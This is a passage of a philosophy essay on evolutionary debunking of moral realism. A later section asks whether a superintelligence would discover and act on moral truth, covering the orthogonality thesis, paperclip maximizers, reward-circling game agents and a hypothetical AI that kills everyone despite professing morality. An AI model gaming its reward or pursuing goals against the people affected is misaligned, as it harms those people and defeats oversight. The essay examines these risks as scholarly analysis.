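Katia Vavova asks where debunkers get their own premises. To conclude that evolution misled us, they seem to need the claim that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, which Vavova calls Gap. Gap is plausible, but it is a moral claim, and a Social Darwinist who thought that whatever spreads our genes is right would deny it.

Vavova uses this in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* to pose a dilemma for debunkers. If we may rely on obvious moral claims, realists can use them to correct for evolution's influence. Otherwise, debunkers cannot use Gap, and they have given us no reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken. Appealing instead to the principle that we should give up any belief we have no independent reason to think true would lead to scepticism about everything, because we have no independent reason to trust even perception.

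Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, defends Street by arguing that she need not assert Gap herself. It is enough that realists believe it, since her aim is to show that their view undermines itself. She could also accept Gap as an antirealist and question only whether it is true in the realist's sense. This defense works against a realist who believes Gap but complains when Street uses it, but less well against one who treats both Gap and P as moral beliefs that a realist may rely on until given a reason not to.

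Street may not need Gap. Her comparison with the drifting boat and the lottery comparison both rely on the huge number of possible value judgments. If that is her real argument, Chappell's point about the odds matters more than Vavova's dilemma.

Some critics of third-factor accounts have a more direct argument, which I would put as follows for P.

A belief keeps its justification only if we can suppose that we hold it because of the fact that makes it true, or because of something that also explains that fact. Skarsaune's account meets this condition for the belief that eating fruit is good, since the pleasantness of eating fruit explains both the belief and its truth. But if it is a basic principle that pleasure is good, nothing further explains why the principle is true, so no third factor connects its truth with our belief in it. If we should therefore suspend belief in the principle,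 we should also suspend the beliefs about fruit that depend on it.

This seems to be the strongest objection to using a third-factor account to defend moral knowledge. A realist has to reject its first premise, perhaps by arguing that our belief in basic principles of reasoning would fail the same requirement. Klenk also rejects third-factor replies, but on different grounds. He argues that they succeed only if facts outside a person's perspective can determine whether she has lost her justification, and that even then moral realists do not meet the conditions for success.

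### What the conditional form achieves

Since Skarsaune never asserts P, he does not commit the fallacy himself. Even someone who has suspended judgment about all values can accept his two conditionals. The charge of circularity applies to a realist who also asserts P and concludes that she has moral knowledge.

To illustrate how much depends on that further step, suppose that 80% of a realist's value beliefs are true if P is true, and 20% if P is false. If her credence (degree of confidence) in P is 0.99, she should expect 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 20% = 79.4% of her value beliefs to be true. If it is 0.5, she should expect only 50%. Both of Skarsaune's conditionals hold in either case, so they don't determine which credence she should have. The dispute is about whether learning the evolutionary origins of her belief in P should make her less confident of it.

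Street's adaptive link account gives her some reason to be. If we would have believed P whether or not it was true, then our finding it obvious is no evidence for it. In terms of Bayes's theorem, the odds on P after we take account of our conviction equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

probability that we would believe P if it were true ÷ probability that we would believe P if it were false

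If the two probabilities are the same, the ratio is one and the odds do not change. Our conviction adds nothing.

Berker would object to the second probability. Basic truths about value, if there are any, presumably could not have been false, and he thinks it unreasonable to ask how we would have fared under every merely conceivable set of values. But truths of arithmetic could not have been false either, and a calculator whose display is stuck at 7 still gives us no evidence that 3 + 4 = 7.

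But losing evidence for P is different from gaining evidence against it. With the numbers above, the realist should expect most of her value beliefs to be false only if her credence in P falls below 0.5. Street can't get it that low just by showing that our conviction proves nothing. She also needs a low starting probability for P, such as we would get by spreading our confidence evenly over all the possible systems of values. Chappell starts with a high probability instead, because he finds it much more plausible that pain is bad than that it is good. Street can reply that this is the same evolved conviction again, and that he can't use it to set his starting probability if he can't count it as evidence later. Neither has an argument that the other must accept. A realist who suspends judgment about P avoids the conclusion that most of her value beliefs are false, but she also gives up her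 claim to know that her headaches are bad for her.

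## Whether the argument shows that advanced AI would find and follow moral truth

Some people hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would work out what is right and then do it. This seems to require moral truths for the AI to find, so a defence of realism might seem to support the hope. Skarsaune's paper does not discuss AI. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, write that the literature on aligning AI with appropriate values had not discussed evolutionary debunking arguments. Their paper discusses Street but does not cite Skarsaune. Any bearing his reply has on AI is therefore an inference, which has to be tested against each step of the argument that AI would become moral.

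### Intelligence and goals

The main obstacle to that argument is the orthogonality thesis, stated by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent with a great deal of this skill could use it to count the grains of sand on Boracay or make as many paperclips as possible.

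He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which goals are possible for AI systems, not which are likely.

Bostrom does not assume that moral realism is false, and realism alone does not refute his thesis. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a superintelligence might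 lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

### The convergence argument

Someone who thinks that a superintelligence would be moral needs three premises:

- **Existence.** There are moral truths that hold independently of our attitudes.
- **Knowledge.** A superintelligence would come to know them.
- **Motivation.** Knowing them would move it to act on them, even against its other goals.

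*General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, aims to get people who believe something like this to argue for it rather than assume it. Some have since done so. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues for Knowledge by claiming that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, and that moral facts, if there are any, are among the things to have true beliefs about.

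The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a fuller case in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). He argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover such truths, which nobody can see or touch, he thinks it could discover moral truths too. He would not expect a superintelligence to be right about everything except evolution, though we can imagine such a reasoner, and he sees no more reason to expect one to be wrong about the value of paperclips. He accepts that such an agent is possible in theory, so his claim is about what is likely. He is about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis.

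Müller and Cannon (2022) add that human beings can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that a superintelligence might have this ability but no motive to use it. It could write better ethics papers than anyone and still not care about doing what it ought to do. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would usually have no motive to give up that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

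People change their final goals, but Dung thinks AI may differ from us. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward and the system learns to maximize it. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect rewards by moving in circles indefinitely, and getting better at the game does not lead them to pursue a different goal. These systems have only narrow skills, and Dung admits it is an open question whether designers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But intelligence might influence an agent's values without bringing them closer to the truth.

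One could try to defend Motivation by appealing to strong moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung credits Olle Häggström with the argument that if this view and realism are both true, and we can know moral truths, then a superintelligence would have to be moral. Many philosophers support each view, although Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. His main reply is that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung does not find comforting. Internalism also makes Knowledge harder to defend, because intelligence would no longer be enough for making moral judgments.

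*Against Coercion* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, so being a moral agent does not ensure that an AI acts well.

### What Skarsaune's account would add

If Street's argument works, it counts against Existence, so a successful answer to it helps the convergence argument. But it helps only to a limited extent, because Skarsaune gives no positive argument for independent truths about value. He writes that he does not intend his account to serve as "a general, realist moral epistemology".

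Suppose someone was 60% confident of realism before she read Street and 40% confident afterwards. If Skarsaune persuades her completely, she should return to 60%. Suppose she also thinks that if realism is true, a superintelligence would have a 50% chance of knowing the moral truth, and that if it knew, it would have a 50% chance of acting on it. Her confidence that realism is true and that a superintelligence would both know the moral truth and act on it then rises from 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. Skarsaune gives her no reason to raise either 50% estimate, and his account removes one reason for thinking them high.

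Skarsaune's account does not involve a faculty for detecting moral truth. If we had such a faculty, a more intelligent being might have a better one, which would be a reason to expect advanced AI to find moral truth. But on Skarsaune's account, greater intelligence would not have made our ancestors any more reliable about whether eating fruit was good.

The account also works for almost anything a creature might come to enjoy. Suppose training shaped an AI as selection shaped us, so that it took pleasure in making paperclips and came to judge that making them was good. If P is true and applies to AI, this judgment would usually be correct, because making paperclips would be good for the AI. Skarsaune's account can therefore explain how creatures with very different pleasures could all be right about what is good for them, but it gives no reason to expect them to end up with the same values.

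An AI might instead learn about value from us. If P is true, many human judgments about headaches and happy days are correct, and an AI that learned from human writing could acquire them. It might even improve on them, since it could know better than we do what will please or hurt us. But its basic principles would still come from us. If we had evolved like Street's lions, we would have written that killing other males' young was good, and Skarsaune's account doesn't explain how the AI could find out that it was wrong.

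An AI that could follow debunking arguments might also apply them to its own values. Dale and Saad point out that it would know that humans helped choose those values, and that humans evolved by natural selection and often influence what others value in ways unrelated to the truth. It might then give up even true beliefs it had learned from us.

Skarsaune's account does not help with Motivation either. Because P is agent-relative, an AI that feels nothing has no reason under P to do anything. An AI that enjoys making paperclips has a reason under P to make them, but no reason to spare the people in the way. Skarsaune also holds that we are drawn to things before we judge them good, whereas Motivation requires an AI to first discover that something is good and then come to want it.

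### Learning from pain

A defender of convergence can do better by starting from experience. Someone in agony does not seem to need a theory to know that the agony is bad. Neil Sinhababu and Sharon Hewitt Rawlette both defend realist views on which we learn the value of pleasure and pain from how they feel. Bentham's Bulldog thinks even an agent obsessed with paperclips could learn this way, because once it had experienced pleasure, it would realise that pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips. If he is right, any creature that could suffer would have evidence for P, whatever had shaped its other values.

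Street could reply that the creature's dislike of pain is enough to explain its belief. The argument also requires an AI that can feel. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI without feelings might try to acquire them, as we might try a new experience if aliens told us how good it was. But we would try it because we already want good experiences, and an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need some other reason.

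Even an AI that suffered would learn at most that its own pain was bad for it. Bentham's Bulldog himself thinks it is not obvious that rationality requires anyone to care about others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have an argument that could fill this gap. As Jaquet (2018) explains in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, they concede that evolution explains most of our moral beliefs and leaves them unjustified, but they make an exception for the principle that we should give everyone's well-being equal consideration. People who act on this principle will sometimes sacrifice their most vital interests for strangers, which makes them less likely to pass on their genes, so evolution is unlikely to have produced the belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that we grasp the principle through reason, as we grasp truths of mathematics.

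This is the sort of faculty that Knowledge requires, since a superintelligence should be better at reasoning than we are. (Someone who agrees with McKay that moral reflection is not autonomous will doubt that we have it.)

Guy Kahane objects that we can't use the principle to decide how to act until we know what well-being is, and that evolution presumably shaped our beliefs about that too, including the belief that pleasure is good and pain bad. Some views of well-being seem free of this influence, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths. Jaquet adds another example, the masochistic belief that pain is good. An AI that trusted only beliefs without an evolutionary explanation might therefore decide to cause as much pain as possible, giving everyone's pain equal weight.

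De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2014 that the belief that pain is bad would not have helped us survive, because the feeling of pain already motivates us to avoid it. Jaquet thinks this is not enough, because the belief may still have grown out of an evolved dislike of pain, in which case evolution would have influenced it indirectly. Skarsaune explains such beliefs in this way, so a realist who relies on his account cannot easily deny that evolution influenced them.

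Jaquet's own answer is to combine objectivism about morality with subjectivism about well-being. On this view, torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but pain is bad for us because we dislike it. Evolution does not threaten our belief that pain is bad, because it gave us the dislike that makes the belief true. Skarsaune's definition of realism allows for this view of pain.

Jaquet offers this as a defence of utilitarianism, but it also yields the most promising version of Knowledge. A superintelligence would need reason to grasp the principle of equal consideration, and ordinary evidence to find out what people like and dislike. Intelligence should help with both, if reason can detect an independent moral truth at all. Motivation would still be a problem, because an AI could know what would make everyone's life go well and still care only about making paperclips.

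### Coherent agents with strange values

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values strike us as bizarre but are consistent. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays could be one, and so could the Caligula who lives for torture. On her constructivist view, these agents would not be mistaken about their reasons. If she is right, Existence is false. But a realist can hold that the eccentrics are mistaken and still doubt that any amount of reasoning would show them their mistake.

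Richard Chappell, who defends realism against Street, takes this view in a comment on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He compares the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each coherent and defensible. Reasoning tends to lead us towards a centre, but nothing neutral distinguishes the true centre from the others. From most starting points, we would probably never reach the truth. He thinks we can reasonably believe we started in a good place, but he does not think our intelligence put us there.

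Bentham's Bulldog replies that reasoning lets us grasp new truths, as well as making our beliefs coherent. He thinks someone who at first saw nothing irrational in ignoring pain on future Tuesdays could, on reflection, come to see that it is irrational. Perhaps some people would. But Parfit's man can reason from his existing concern about pain on the other six days of the week, a concern that an AI that had never cared about pain would lack.
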